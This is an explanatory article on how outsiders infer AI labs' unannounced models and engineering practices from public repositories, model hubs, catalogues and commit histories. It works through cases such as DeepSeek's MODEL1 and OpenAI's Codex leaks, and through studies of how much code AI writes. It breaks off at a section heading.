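# Inferring AI Labs' Internal Practices from Public Repositories, Model Hubs and Other Open Traces

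## What can be seen of an AI lab from outside

AI labs are organisations that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. They do most of this work in private, but they publish software, research papers, safety documents and sometimes the models themselves. Their cloud providers and customers also publish records. An open trace is any publicly accessible record that contains information about a lab's internal work, whether or not the lab intended it to. Researchers, journalists, forecasters and government officials use open traces to work out what labs have not announced, such as when the next model is coming, how a lab trained its last one, how much of its own programming AI now does, and whether it is keeping its safety promises.

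### What labs keep to themselves

Since 2023 a group of researchers, mostly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has scored the big developers on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute (the total arithmetic used to train a model) and what happens once people use the models. The drop probably overstates the change in transparency, since the group made several indicators harder to meet that year.

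But much is still undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI and Google, no points for information about the model itself. The basic indicator in that category covers a model's size, components and architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Only 30% of the companies that CRFM contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% the year before. Even this standard measure of openness relies partly on outside research, because CRFM had to gather the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and used an AI agent to find what its staff had missed.

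Labs have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. A training recipe is what competitors would most like to copy, and a list of training data invites copyright suits. But secrecy makes it hard for people who regulate AI or have to plan around it to know how far the technology has advanced. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that its internal "Model 2" was better than Claude Mythos 5, which Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) described as the company's top public model. Anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its products would have underestimated it, without being able to tell by how much.

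Outsiders also want to check whether labs keep their promises. They usually look at the system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards (a "model card" is similar and often shorter). Outsiders can also see when a document is missing or late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* recounts that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and that Google released the model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about the public commitments it had made.

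### Code, models and the records around them

Much of the evidence sits in places built for programmers, and a reader needs a few of their words.

A repository is a project's folder, with the revision history of every file in it. GitHub, the main site for hosting repositories, lets owners make them public for anyone to read or private to themselves and chosen collaborators. A commit is one recorded change. Git, the software that tracks these changes, saves each commit with its author, its time and a short message about what changed. It also calculates a unique 40-character ID from the commit's contents, so nobody can alter an old commit and keep the same ID. An owner can still overwrite the public history with a force push, and then the old version survives only where somebody had already copied it. A pull request is a proposed change that others can discuss, accept or reject. For an outsider,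 the discussion is often more useful than the code, because people explain there why they want the change.

A commit trailer is a structured line at the end of a commit message. The Git manual gives the example of "Signed-off-by:" followed by a person's name and email address. AI coding tools add trailers too. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ends its commits with a "Co-Authored-By" line that includes the name of the model in use. Users can reword this line or turn it off.

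CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives two reasons why a secretive company would publish code, using Microsoft's machine-learning package SynapseML as its example. Outside users find and report bugs for free, and people who like the package are more likely to pay for Azure, the Microsoft cloud service it works well with. A company can get both benefits without revealing any of its research plans, which is one reason public code is such a partial sample of what a lab does.

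A model hub is a site, similar to GitHub, where people store, describe and download model files. The biggest, Hugging Face, hosts over two million models in Git-based repositories, each with its commit history. The two most useful files to an outsider are the model card and the config file. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the card's fields can include the licence, the training datasets and the "base model" from which the model was adapted. The uploader fills in these fields and may leave them blank. The config file is a small text file that lists the model's dimensions and settings, such as its number of layers. Software needs those values to load the model correctly, so a lab that wants people to run its model can hardly omit them or get them wrong. All else equal, records that software depends on are therefore more trustworthy than descriptions written only for readers.

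An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. This is a weaker standard than open source. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) describes criticism of companies for "open-washing", or marketing models as open source when they are open-weight at most. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26 in the 2025 transparency scores, although both release weights. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025), most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration before release. The public commit log of such a model on the hub typically begins after the interesting development decisions have been made.

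Software researchers were mining repositories long before anyone applied the method to AI labs. *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (2023) cites a 2004 paper on the perils of mining SourceForge, an older hosting site, and a 2014 one on GitHub. In *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024) drew on records of more than 380,000 models to study carbon emissions and maintenance. They warn that the hub keeps old file versions and commit messages but not, for instance, past download counts, which researchers have to record at the time. Such studies look for patterns across many repositories, so one odd repository hardly matters, whereas an inference about a single lab may depend on one line in one file.

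### Four kinds of trace

It helps to sort traces by how they came to be public, because that affects how far to trust them.

Labs publish some traces of their work on purpose, including papers, system cards, model weights, code libraries and job adverts. These are the easiest to read and the most complete, but the lab has chosen what to include. A paper with a long section on architecture and one sentence on training data reflects a decision about what to share.

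Labs leave some traces by accident. An engineer mentions an unreleased model in a comment or test file, and nobody catches it before the code goes public. This is how the name "MODEL1" turned up in DeepSeek's code. Such mentions are useful evidence because nobody wrote them to impress outsiders, but they come with no explanation, and the lab can delete them within the hour.

The law requires a third kind of public information. Stanford HAI points to statutes in California and the European Union that mandate transparency from AI developers. Older legal requirements produce stock-market filings, court records and planning applications for data centres. False statements in these documents can bring penalties, so the documents tend to be accurate about what the law requires them to cover, but they usually leave out anything else.

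The last kind comes from third parties, such as cloud catalogues, resellers and customers. *Anthropic和OpenAI新模型，被曝即将上线* (梦瑶, 2026), a round-up of rumours written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in October 2026, includes several examples. Microsoft's developers had merged a change into a public repository that made "gpt-6.1-terra", a model OpenAI had not announced, the default judge in 18 evaluation set-ups. A catalogue for one Azure region had listed Anthropic's unannounced Fable 5.5 as "GenerallyAvailable" until the entry disappeared. JPMorgan and Meta were also rumoured to be testing Fable 5.5 already. The merged change is the strongest evidence, because anyone can look it up and see its date and author. The Azure entry is weaker, because readers have to trust whoever copied it before it disappeared, and the claim about JPMorgan and Meta is hearsay.

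Third parties can also offer a model without revealing who made it. In August 2026 a model under the name Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models in one place. It was free and could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at a time. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that the model's provider kept every prompt users sent and had not given its name. The listing shows that somebody has such a model, but outsiders can only infer who.

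### Where public evidence stops

The fullest definition of open evidence comes from human rights investigation. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) is a manual for investigating war crimes and human rights abuses, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. It counts as open any information that a member of the public can "observe, purchase or request" without special legal status or unauthorised access. A site that requires a login still qualifies if anyone can register, and so does a paid database if anyone can buy access. "Request" refers to requests made to public bodies under freedom-of-information laws. Information that investigators get by talking to people is closed source, so messaging a lab's employee to ask what the team is building doesn't count. Such information may make good journalism, but readers can't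 check it for themselves.

Once someone has posted hacked or leaked material, anyone can see it, and the manual accepts that it is then "technically" open source. The manual adds that legal and ethical limits may still apply to its use. Courts may refuse to admit it as evidence. Trade-secret law, which differs from country to country, may apply to anyone who uses a stolen file knowing how it got out. Investigators also often cannot establish who produced a leaked file or whether anyone has altered it.

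PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026; OSINT is short for open source intelligence) puts "We don't hack" first among its rules and warns that the line blurs quickly when the information is "one more click away". Public code can put a lab's private information that close, because programmers sometimes commit an access token, a string that works in place of a password, by mistake. Anyone may read the commit and report that the lab was careless, but using the token to look inside the lab's private repositories is unauthorised access, however easy it is. Breaking a website's terms of service, for example by copying its pages in bulk, is less serious. OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center note that it is not illegal in itself, though the site may bar whoever does it.

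A lab's own mistake, such as Anthropic's accidental release of Claude Code's source code, falls between those cases. Nobody broke in, but the company did not consent to publication and still owns the code. An analyst can describe what such a file contains with a fairly clear conscience. Republishing all of it is harder to defend, particularly if it includes customers' details or security weaknesses, because the people this would hurt had no part in the mistake.

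### From observation to conclusion

Every inference from an open trace starts with an observation that other people can check and draws a conclusion about something they cannot. A linking assumption connects the two, and writers very often leave it out.

A settings file in the Microsoft repository contains the name gpt-6.1-terra, and readers concluded that OpenAI was about to release a model of that name. This assumes that engineers at a partner company write such names into settings only when a release is near. That might be so, but the name might also be a placeholder, or belong to a model that OpenAI would go on to rename, delay or drop. These possibilities don't cast doubt on the observation, so arguing about whether a screenshot is genuine often misses the weak point, which is the assumption about why the name is there.

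Suppose that 40% of a lab's public commits have a trailer that credits an AI tool. To conclude that AI writes 40% of the lab's code, one has to assume that the trailer is present whenever the tool did the work, that commits are similar in size, and that public code resembles private code. The first assumption is doubtful because, according to Anthropic's documentation, any user can turn the trailer off.

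A linking assumption is easier to argue about once it has numbers in it. The ones that follow are purely illustrative. Say that the chance of a lab releasing a new model within the next 30 days is 20%. Say too that the model's name appears in public code before 60% of releases, and that such a name also appears in 10% of the months that lead to no release. Out of 100 months, then:

| | Name appears | No name appears | Total |
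|---|---|---|---|
| Release within 30 days | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No release | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A name appears in 20 of the months, and a release follows in 12 of those. Seeing the name therefore raises the chance of a release from 20% to 60%. As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

P(release | name) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

In the table, a release follows 8 of the 80 months without a name, so seeing no name lowers the chance of a release from 20% to 10%.

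The linking assumption is now the pair of rates, 60% and 10%, and their ratio, six to one, is the strength of the evidence. If engineers are careless with names and one turns up in 30% of the months with no release, the same sighting raises the chance of a release to only 33%. The chance before the sighting matters as much. For a lab that releases a model in just 5% of months, the original six-to-one evidence raises the chance to 24%, and a headline announcing an imminent launch would be wrong about three times in four.

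The rate of false alarms is the hardest of the three inputs to estimate, because people remember the names that became products and few record the ones that didn't. Some of the evidence also disappears, as the Azure entry for Fable 5.5 did. Estimating the rate requires logging each name when it turns up, before knowing whether it will become a product.

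## Spotting unreleased models in public code

Customers expect a new model to work on launch day in the software they already use, so engineers have to prepare that software beforehand. When they do this in a public repository, anyone can read the model's name there before the lab announces it.

### Why the name comes before the model

An open-weight model needs a serving program to load its weights and answer requests, and a model with a new internal design will not run until somebody writes code for it. The documentation of vLLM, a widely used serving program, lists a component called DeepseekV4FlashMLAAttention, which handles one step of the computation for one family of models. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* describes how a rival program, SGLang, could run DeepSeek V4 on the day it came out, which requires starting the work before the release. SGLang's developers thank DeepSeek for collaborating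 with them.

Outsiders need no serving code for a closed model, because it runs only on its owner's machines, but they do need its identifier, the exact string that tells the company's servers which model to use. OpenAI develops much of Codex, its agent for writing and editing code, in a public GitHub repository. According to OpenAI's *Codex Models*, users choose a model by writing its identifier, such as "gpt-5.5", in a settings file, and the app uses a recommended model if they choose none. Codex also has a built-in list of models, where an entry can include the oldest version of the app that works with the model. This gives OpenAI a reason to release a compatible version of the app before the model.

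Some features work only on recent models. Engineers who add or test such a feature have to write a cutoff into their code, such as "this version or newer". If the feature is for the next model, the cutoff contains that model's name.

Coding agents also label the changes they make, and the label may include the model's name, as in Claude Code's commit trailers. When staff try out an unreleased model on public code, its name can end up in the public history without anyone typing it.

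These routes reveal different things about a model. Serving code has to fit the model's design, but engineers can label the model however they like. An identifier in an app is usually close to the product name but reveals almost nothing about the design. A signature shows that somebody has used the model, but it may give only a codename. Names also leak through model hubs, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss repositories in 2025.

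### DeepSeek's MODEL1

The best-documented case comes from serving code. For each token it reads, a language model calculates two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them to avoid recalculating them. This KV cache takes up much of a GPU's memory when the text is long. During attention, the model compares the current token with the stored keys to decide how much of each stored value to use. FlashMLA is DeepSeek's public library of fast GPU code for attention, so it has to match the cache layout of each DeepSeek model exactly.

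In January 2026 developers noticed the unfamiliar label "MODEL1" in DeepSeek's GitHub code. *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported that the label appeared 28 times across 114 files. The 114 must be the number of files searched, since 28 mentions can appear in at most 28 files. According to TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, the code listed MODEL1 alongside "V32", the label for DeepSeek's current model, V3.2. The two differed in how they laid out the cache, skipped less relevant tokens and decoded 8-bit numbers. These differences were good evidence of a separate design, and most readers concluded that MODEL1 was DeepSeek V4.

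The press also reported a launch date. TechNode separately reported that developers had found the label and that, according to earlier reporting, DeepSeek planned to release V4 around the Lunar New Year, in mid-February. The summary line above Gülen's article merged the two into the claim that "the GitHub discovery suggests a mid-February launch". Nothing in the reported code indicated a February launch. The code would have looked much the same in January whether DeepSeek was going to launch in February or in April, so the likelihood ratio was close to one and, by Bayes' rule, the find should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the date.

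DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026) reported. That was about 94 days after the discovery and 66 days after the Lunar New Year. V4 also missed other expected dates besides February. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move*, a newsletter article published some weeks after the MODEL1 find, expected V4 "this week". It also recounts reports that DeepSeek had planned V4 for the first half of 2025 but delayed it because its chief executive was dissatisfied with the results. Given that record, a rumoured date deserved little trust even without the confusion about its source.

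### Which guesses about V4 held

The guesses about V4's design were more accurate than the guesses about its release date. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the model in enough detail to check the design guesses.

| Guess before launch | Where it came from | V4 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention works on vectors of 512 numbers, down from 576 | FlashMLA code | Right |
| Smaller cache entries, mostly in 8-bit numbers | FlashMLA code | Right |
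| A second, "extra" cache | FlashMLA code | Right, but nobody explained its purpose |
| Support for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips | FlashMLA code | Right |
| Attention to selected tokens only | FlashMLA code | Partly right: some layers select compressed groups of tokens |
| Values that carry position information | FlashMLA code | Right, for a different reason |
| mHC, a new way of connecting layers | DeepSeek's research papers | Right |
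| Engram, a lookup memory | DeepSeek's research papers and online discussion | Wrong: arrived in V4.1 |
| Handles images and video | Press reports | Wrong: still in development |

The cache entries give the most precise check. PaperAgent, in *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*, compared the new code with the old and found that an entry took 576 bytes for MODEL1, against 656 for V3.2. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each entry consists of 512 numbers. The last 64 carry information about the token's position, and the model stores them in a two-byte format. The other 448 take one byte each. That makes:

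448 × 1 + 64 × 2 = 576 bytes

The sum leaves out the small scaling factors that one-byte storage also requires. DeepSeek had not commented on MODEL1 when Gülen wrote, so this exact match is some of the best evidence that MODEL1 was V4.

PaperAgent also found new settings for an extra cache, including "extra_k_cache", but didn't explain what the cache was for. LMSYS's developers describe the same setting in their account of the finished model. V4 stores the most recent 128 tokens in full, and many of its layers add a second store in which each entry stands for a group of earlier tokens. The groups advance four tokens at a time in some layers and 128 in others. FlashMLA takes both stores in a single call. This compression is the main reason V4's larger version needs only 10% of V3.2's cache memory at a million tokens. The January write-ups noticed this sign of V4's most important change three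 months early, but none worked out what it meant.

The guess about position information shows how a correct reading of the code can come with a wrong explanation. Developers had named the feature "Value Vector Position Awareness". Data Party THU, in *What DeepSeek’s Secret “Model1” Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM*, an article from a Tsinghua University research centre's account, explained it as a remedy for position information that fades over long texts. The actual purpose was to save memory. As vLLM's developers explain, V4 uses a single vector as both key and value, which halves the storage. Keys need position information, which the model adds by rotating the vector through an angle that depends on the token's place in the text. If the value is the same vector, it comes out rotated too, and the model has to correct for that. Write c for a stored vector, R for the rotation, and a for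 the weight that the token at position i gives to the one at position j. V4 then applies the opposite rotation to the result:

R(−i) · Σ a(i,j) R(j) c(j) = Σ a(i,j) R(j − i) c(j)

After the correction, only the distance between the two tokens matters. The position information in the values was a side effect that DeepSeek's engineers had to manage.

Data Party THU's article, which relied on Google's AI model Gemini to read the commits, incorrectly splits V3.2's 576 numbers into 128 for position and 448 for everything else. V3.2 uses 64 and 512. The figures 128 and 448 fit MODEL1's cache entry, measured in bytes, so Gemini's output seems to mix up the two models. The mistake is easy to miss because both pairs add up to 576.

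The clearest failure was the prediction that MODEL1 would use Engram, which nobody appears to have got from the code. Engram is a memory module that looks up stored facts in a table, so that the model does not have to work them out afresh. DeepSeek's researchers had published a paper on it in January. Data Party THU credited the prediction to "community discussions", and Recode China AI later made the stronger claim that there were references to Engram "throughout the codebase". *DeepSeek-V4* mentions the technique only as something to explore in future. Engram arrived one version later, when LMSYS (2026) described it in September as a core component of V4.1, with tables holding 189 GiB of weights. The people who correctly guessed mHC had also assumed that the next DeepSeek model would use a technique from a recent DeepSeek paper. A lab's papers are a fair guide to what it is trying, but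 they don't reliably show which version will include it.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI doesn't publish its main models' weights, so the traces of unreleased models in its code are mostly names. On 27 February 2026, one of its engineers opened a pull request in the Codex repository to let the agent view images at full resolution. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026), the draft would skip image compression if the model was "GPT-5.4 or newer". The latest Codex model at the time was GPT-5.3-Codex, released three weeks earlier. Within hours the line read "gpt-5.3-codex or newer", but people had already taken screenshots.

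PiunikaWeb pointed out that the line might have been a slip or a placeholder. An engineer who expects the next model to be 5.4 can type that number without knowing anything about the model. Some separate evidence came from an OpenAI employee, who had accidentally posted a picture of the Codex app with GPT-5.4 in its model menu. A second pull request, which had appeared by 2 March, passed "gpt-5.4" to a function as the model to use and added a command to "toggle Fast mode for GPT-5.4". This was stronger evidence than the cutoff, since few engineers would write a switch for a feature of a model they were only guessing at. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, six days after the first pull request.

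The same article also gives a reason to be cautious about predicted launch dates. PiunikaWeb had earlier spotted tests in ChatGPT that seemed to point to a version 5.3 launching on a Thursday, but the launch did not happen.

The first trace of GPT-5.6 appeared outside the repository. Codersera's *OpenAI May 2026* (2026), a vendor's round-up covering the weeks to 28 May, noted that a GPT-5.6 entry had briefly appeared in Codex's logs. On 1 June, another vendor's blog post, tokenmixai's *GPT-5.6 Is Real (a Codex Log Says So)* (2026), checked other claims about the model. It found videos and articles advertising benchmark scores, but none linked to OpenAI and most linked to one another. The only real trace it found was the log entry, which had already disappeared and seemed to control which users would get which model.

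In June, a pull request in the Codex repository kept GPT-5.6 from becoming a default model. Engineers only need to exclude a model this way if the software might otherwise choose it, so the change suggested that GPT-5.6 was already in Codex's list of available models or would soon be added. It also suggested that OpenAI did not intend to give everyone access to the model straight away.

That fits what happened, although the code could not have shown why. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to about twenty partner organisations. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the company limited the launch at the request of the US government, which had seen the models' capabilities beforehand. The traces also had only one name, whereas Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, describes three models, a flagship, a balanced model and a cheap one for high volumes. Someone could have correctly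 inferred in early June that "GPT-5.6 is coming soon", but would have been wrong to plan on using it that month.

### Signatures and codenames

In August 2026, agent signatures in OpenAI's public code contained the names of two unknown models, "gpt-mewfour" and "gpt-nathree". Unlike a cutoff or a placeholder, a signature is good evidence that a model exists, because an agent normally adds one only after doing some work. This assumes that the tool filled in the name itself and that nobody had set it to something else.

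Working out which models these were is much harder. Neither name is in OpenAI's product line. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month, so there were at least three candidates for two codenames. Either codename could also belong to an experimental version that OpenAI never released. The names end in "four" and "three", which might be version numbers or a joke.

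Spending data also supports the idea that staff were using unreleased models that summer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, reproduced a chart OpenAI had published of its researchers' spending on coding agents. The median researcher's daily spending rose from about $150 in July to about $600 in late August. Willison's best guess was that employees had gained access to the future GPT-6 Astra in late July. If so, they had it for around five weeks before the public did, and any public code they wrote with it could have revealed a signature. The timing makes Astra a reasonable candidate for one of the codenames, but any other model that staff were testing in August would fit equally well.

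The identifier "gpt-6-astra" appeared in September with the product's full name. This was almost too late to be useful, since Willison was already using the released model by 5 September.

### Sightings in October and November 2026

Some of the autumn's sightings came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's partners. The name "gpt-6.1-terra" in Microsoft's public repository proved accurate when OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name was also spotted that autumn, came out in November.

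OpenAI's names had also become more informative. In a comment that Willison quoted on 28 October, an OpenAI employee explained that the company orders its models by size, from Luna through Terra and Sol to Astra, and that the number reflects the order of release and the size of the improvement. Anyone who sees "gpt-6.2-astra" in a settings file can now infer a modest update to the largest model. The price of GPT-6.1 Terra fits this scheme, since by Willison's account it costs about ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna and roughly half as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. A name therefore gives some information about a model's design, but only if OpenAI keeps to its convention.

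By contrast, no "Fable 5.5" had appeared by early December, although the Azure catalogue entry, which listed the model as already on sale, was the most definite claim in any of these cases. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It may have changed the number, Fable 5.5 may be a different model that is yet to come, or someone at Microsoft may have filled in the entry with a guess. The sighting counts as a success if the prediction was "Anthropic will soon release a new Fable", which came true within weeks, but not if it was "Fable 5.5 is about to launch". Once the result is known, it is easy to slide from the second prediction to the first.

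### Scoring the cases

To avoid that slide, the table below gives separate scores for whether a matching model came out, whether the name was right, whether the trace led to correct claims about the design, and whether people inferred the right date. Lead time runs from the first known public sighting to the first release, counting limited previews as releases. Where only the month of a sighting is known, the table gives the longest possible lead time.

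| Trace | Existence | Name | Design | Date | Lead time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODEL1 (January) | Yes: DeepSeek V4 | No: a placeholder | Mostly right where it rested on code | Wrong by more than two months | About 94 |
| "GPT-5.4 or newer" (February) | Yes | Yes | One hint: full-resolution images | None given | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 in a log (May) and a pull request (June) | Yes | Partly: three models shared the number | Nothing | None given | At least 29 for the log, at most 25 for the pull request |
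| gpt-mewfour and gpt-nathree (August) | In use, but no confirmed product | No: codenames | Nothing | None given | Unknown |
| gpt-6-astra (September) | Yes | Yes | Nothing | None given | At most 4 |
| gpt-6.1-terra (October) | Yes | Yes | Relative size, from the name | "Soon" was right | At most 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (October–November) | Yes | Yes | Relative size, from the name | "Soon" was right | Under 60 |
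| Fable 5.5 (October) | Not by early December | No: Fable 5.2 came out | Nothing | Wrong: listed as already available | None |

The trace with the least informative name had the longest lead time before launch, while the exact product name "gpt-6-astra" appeared only days before. A plausible reason is that engineers have to write code for a new attention design long before anyone needs to name the product, but they need to add the final identifier to an app only when launch is close. Eight cases from three labs are too few to establish that this pattern holds more generally. If it does, an analyst who finds a final product name in a lab's own app can reasonably expect a release within weeks, but one who finds a placeholder in serving code should not guess a release date.

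Six of the table's eight rows ended in a matching release, but the table can't be used to estimate how often names found in code become products, because it covers cases striking enough for people to take screenshots and journalists to write about them. The lead times are also selective, since only released models have them. A fair count would need to include cases like the Thursday launch that never happened, which was mentioned in passing in an article about GPT-5.4.

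## Measuring how labs write software from their commit histories

Public code can also show how much software a lab's engineers produce and how that changes over time. Forecasters want these figures because AI that speeds up AI research could make AI progress accelerate. The labs have the best data but choose which numbers to publish, whereas anyone can analyse a public commit history.

An experiment would be a more direct test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who used AI on a randomly chosen set of their tasks and did the rest without it. They took 19% longer with AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR doesn't trust the newer numbers, because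 many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. These were probably the people and tasks that AI helps most.

Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to produce them. But nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

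### Epoch AI's study of Codex

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used estimates to fill that gap. It studied OpenAI's public Codex repository.

The Codex team "squashes" each pull request when merging it, combining its commits into one commit in the main history. The title of each squashed commit ends with the pull request's number, which makes finished changes easy to count. Epoch found 7,524 of these commits between April 2025 and June 2026, from 497 accounts. To separate OpenAI's core team from outside volunteers, it kept only the 41 people GitHub labelled as collaborators with write access. It also removed automated accounts and six pull requests that brought in code from elsewhere or restored code the team had removed.

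Epoch then used three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to estimate how many hours each change would have taken one experienced engineer who knew the codebase but had no AI tools. Epoch gave the models the change's title, description and commit messages, the number of lines changed in each file, and a sample of the code. It took the median estimate, divided it evenly among the days when the contributor made commits for that change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

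Suppose an engineer makes commits toward a 30-hour change on Monday and Tuesday, and also finishes a 10-hour change on Tuesday. Monday gets 15 hours and Tuesday gets 25. Nobody can do 25 hours of work by hand in a day, so if the estimates are right, the engineer must have had help. Epoch calls each pairing of a person and a day a contributor-day. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
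|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) |

Epoch's main result is that the share rose from 2% to 8% in a year. The 2% is a weak baseline because it represents only two days out of 101. The later quarters are more informative, with the share staying at about 1% through the second half of 2025 and then rising sharply in early 2026. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every day as independent even though all the days come from just 41 people. A few engineers changing how they work could account for much of the rise.

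The estimated hours are much less certain than the trend. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates are double the true hours, then 8% of days in the last quarter contained at least 12 hours of work, which a very determined engineer could do by hand. A constant error like this would leave the upward trend intact, but an error that grew over time would distort it. The error might grow if AI-written code is longer than human code for the same function and the models give higher estimates for longer code, although Epoch instructed them not to treat length as effort.

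The method comes from METR's Amy Deng. In METR (2026), Deng applied it to 5,305 transcripts of seven colleagues working with Claude Code, and estimated that they finished the tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster than they would have by hand. Deng checked the AI judge against 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and mostly too high. That check doesn't carry over to Epoch's study, because the models there saw finished changes instead of transcripts. Epoch found that giving the models more time to think, or access to all the code, barely changed their answers on 20 pull requests, which shows that the estimates are stable but not that they are right.

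Even perfect estimates would not show how much time AI saved, because without it the Codex team would have built less software or built it differently. Epoch therefore treats its figures as an upper limit. Deng had earlier looked at eight pull requests from one colleague and found that the colleague would not have done about half the work without AI.

An engineer who works for three days and commits only at the end appears in the repository to have done all the work in one day. The people who build a coding agent are also likely to be among its heaviest users, so other teams at OpenAI may have gained less from it. And the method requires each change to be visible separately, so a change in how OpenAI publishes Codex commits can end the data series early.

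### A wider sample with a different yardstick

*The Open Source Engineering Performance Report* (Malina and Bachel, 2026) covers 65 public repositories belonging to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Vercel. Malina and Bachel disclose in their author notes that their company, Navigara, builds tools for measuring engineers' performance. The company therefore benefits if managers believe such measurements are meaningful.

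Navigara scores each commit with a formula based on the complexity of the change and the surrounding code, with deductions for copied code and for quickly rewriting one's own recent work. The average score per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was 117% higher than a year before, but only 14% higher than in the previous quarter (95% interval −3.5% to +32.7%).

Averages like these can rise because less productive people leave the sample, and the number of engineers fell that quarter, from 781 to 699. Navigara therefore also followed the 388 engineers active in every quarter. Their scores rose 81% over the year but just 1.4% over the quarter, so most of the quarterly rise came from changes in who was counted. The yearly rise is much more reliable, although it may not apply to engineers who came and went.

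What the yearly rise measures is less clear. The number of commits per engineer went up 13%, while the score per commit went up 93%:

1.127 × 1.928 = 2.17

Almost all of the growth therefore comes from higher scores per commit. Engineers may be doing harder work or putting more into each commit. Navigara makes no claim about how much of the rise is due to AI. It chose OpenAI, Cloudflare and Vercel because they often boast about AI's effect on their engineers, so the sample is not representative of the industry.

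OpenAI's figures are the most dramatic but also the least reliable. Its score per engineer rose 622% in a year, but the starting figure came from 18 people, below Navigara's minimum of 20. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, when there were 25 people, the rise was 199%. Most of OpenAI's eight repositories in the study are libraries and tools that help outside programmers use its models. Codex is also among the eight, so this result is not fully independent of Epoch's.

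### Counting AI signatures

A simpler approach is to count the commits that an AI tool has signed. Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Paul Kinlan, reports that Claude Code accounted for 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits on GitHub in the week of 29 September 2025, or about 0.7%. In the week of 16 March 2026, it accounted for 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%.

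All AI coding tools together came to roughly 5%, which would mean that Claude Code did about nine-tenths of the AI-assisted work on GitHub. That is hard to believe. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks signed work daily, also records how often people download each tool from npm, a widely used site for software packages. It found 10.9 million downloads a week for Codex and 8.2 million for Claude Code. Download counts don't measure users, and many people install Claude Code by another route, but these figures don't support a nine-to-one lead.

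The most likely explanation is that some tools sign their commits and others don't. Claude Code adds its trailer by default, whereas Gemini CLI and some other tools commit under the programmer's own name. Amplifying found no public mark that identifies these tools. A tool that signs by default will look more popular than one that doesn't, even if people use both equally.

A change in how tools sign commits can also look like a change in how people work. If a tool's next version stops signing, its measured share will drop sharply even if people use it as much as before. The counts also don't measure how much of the work the AI did, since commits differ so much in size. Amplifying describes all its counts as a floor, and the 4.5% is best read as one too. Most of the people behind those commits don't work for AI labs, so the figure is evidence of how fast the tools are spreading, but it reveals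 very little about how Anthropic or OpenAI write their own software.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

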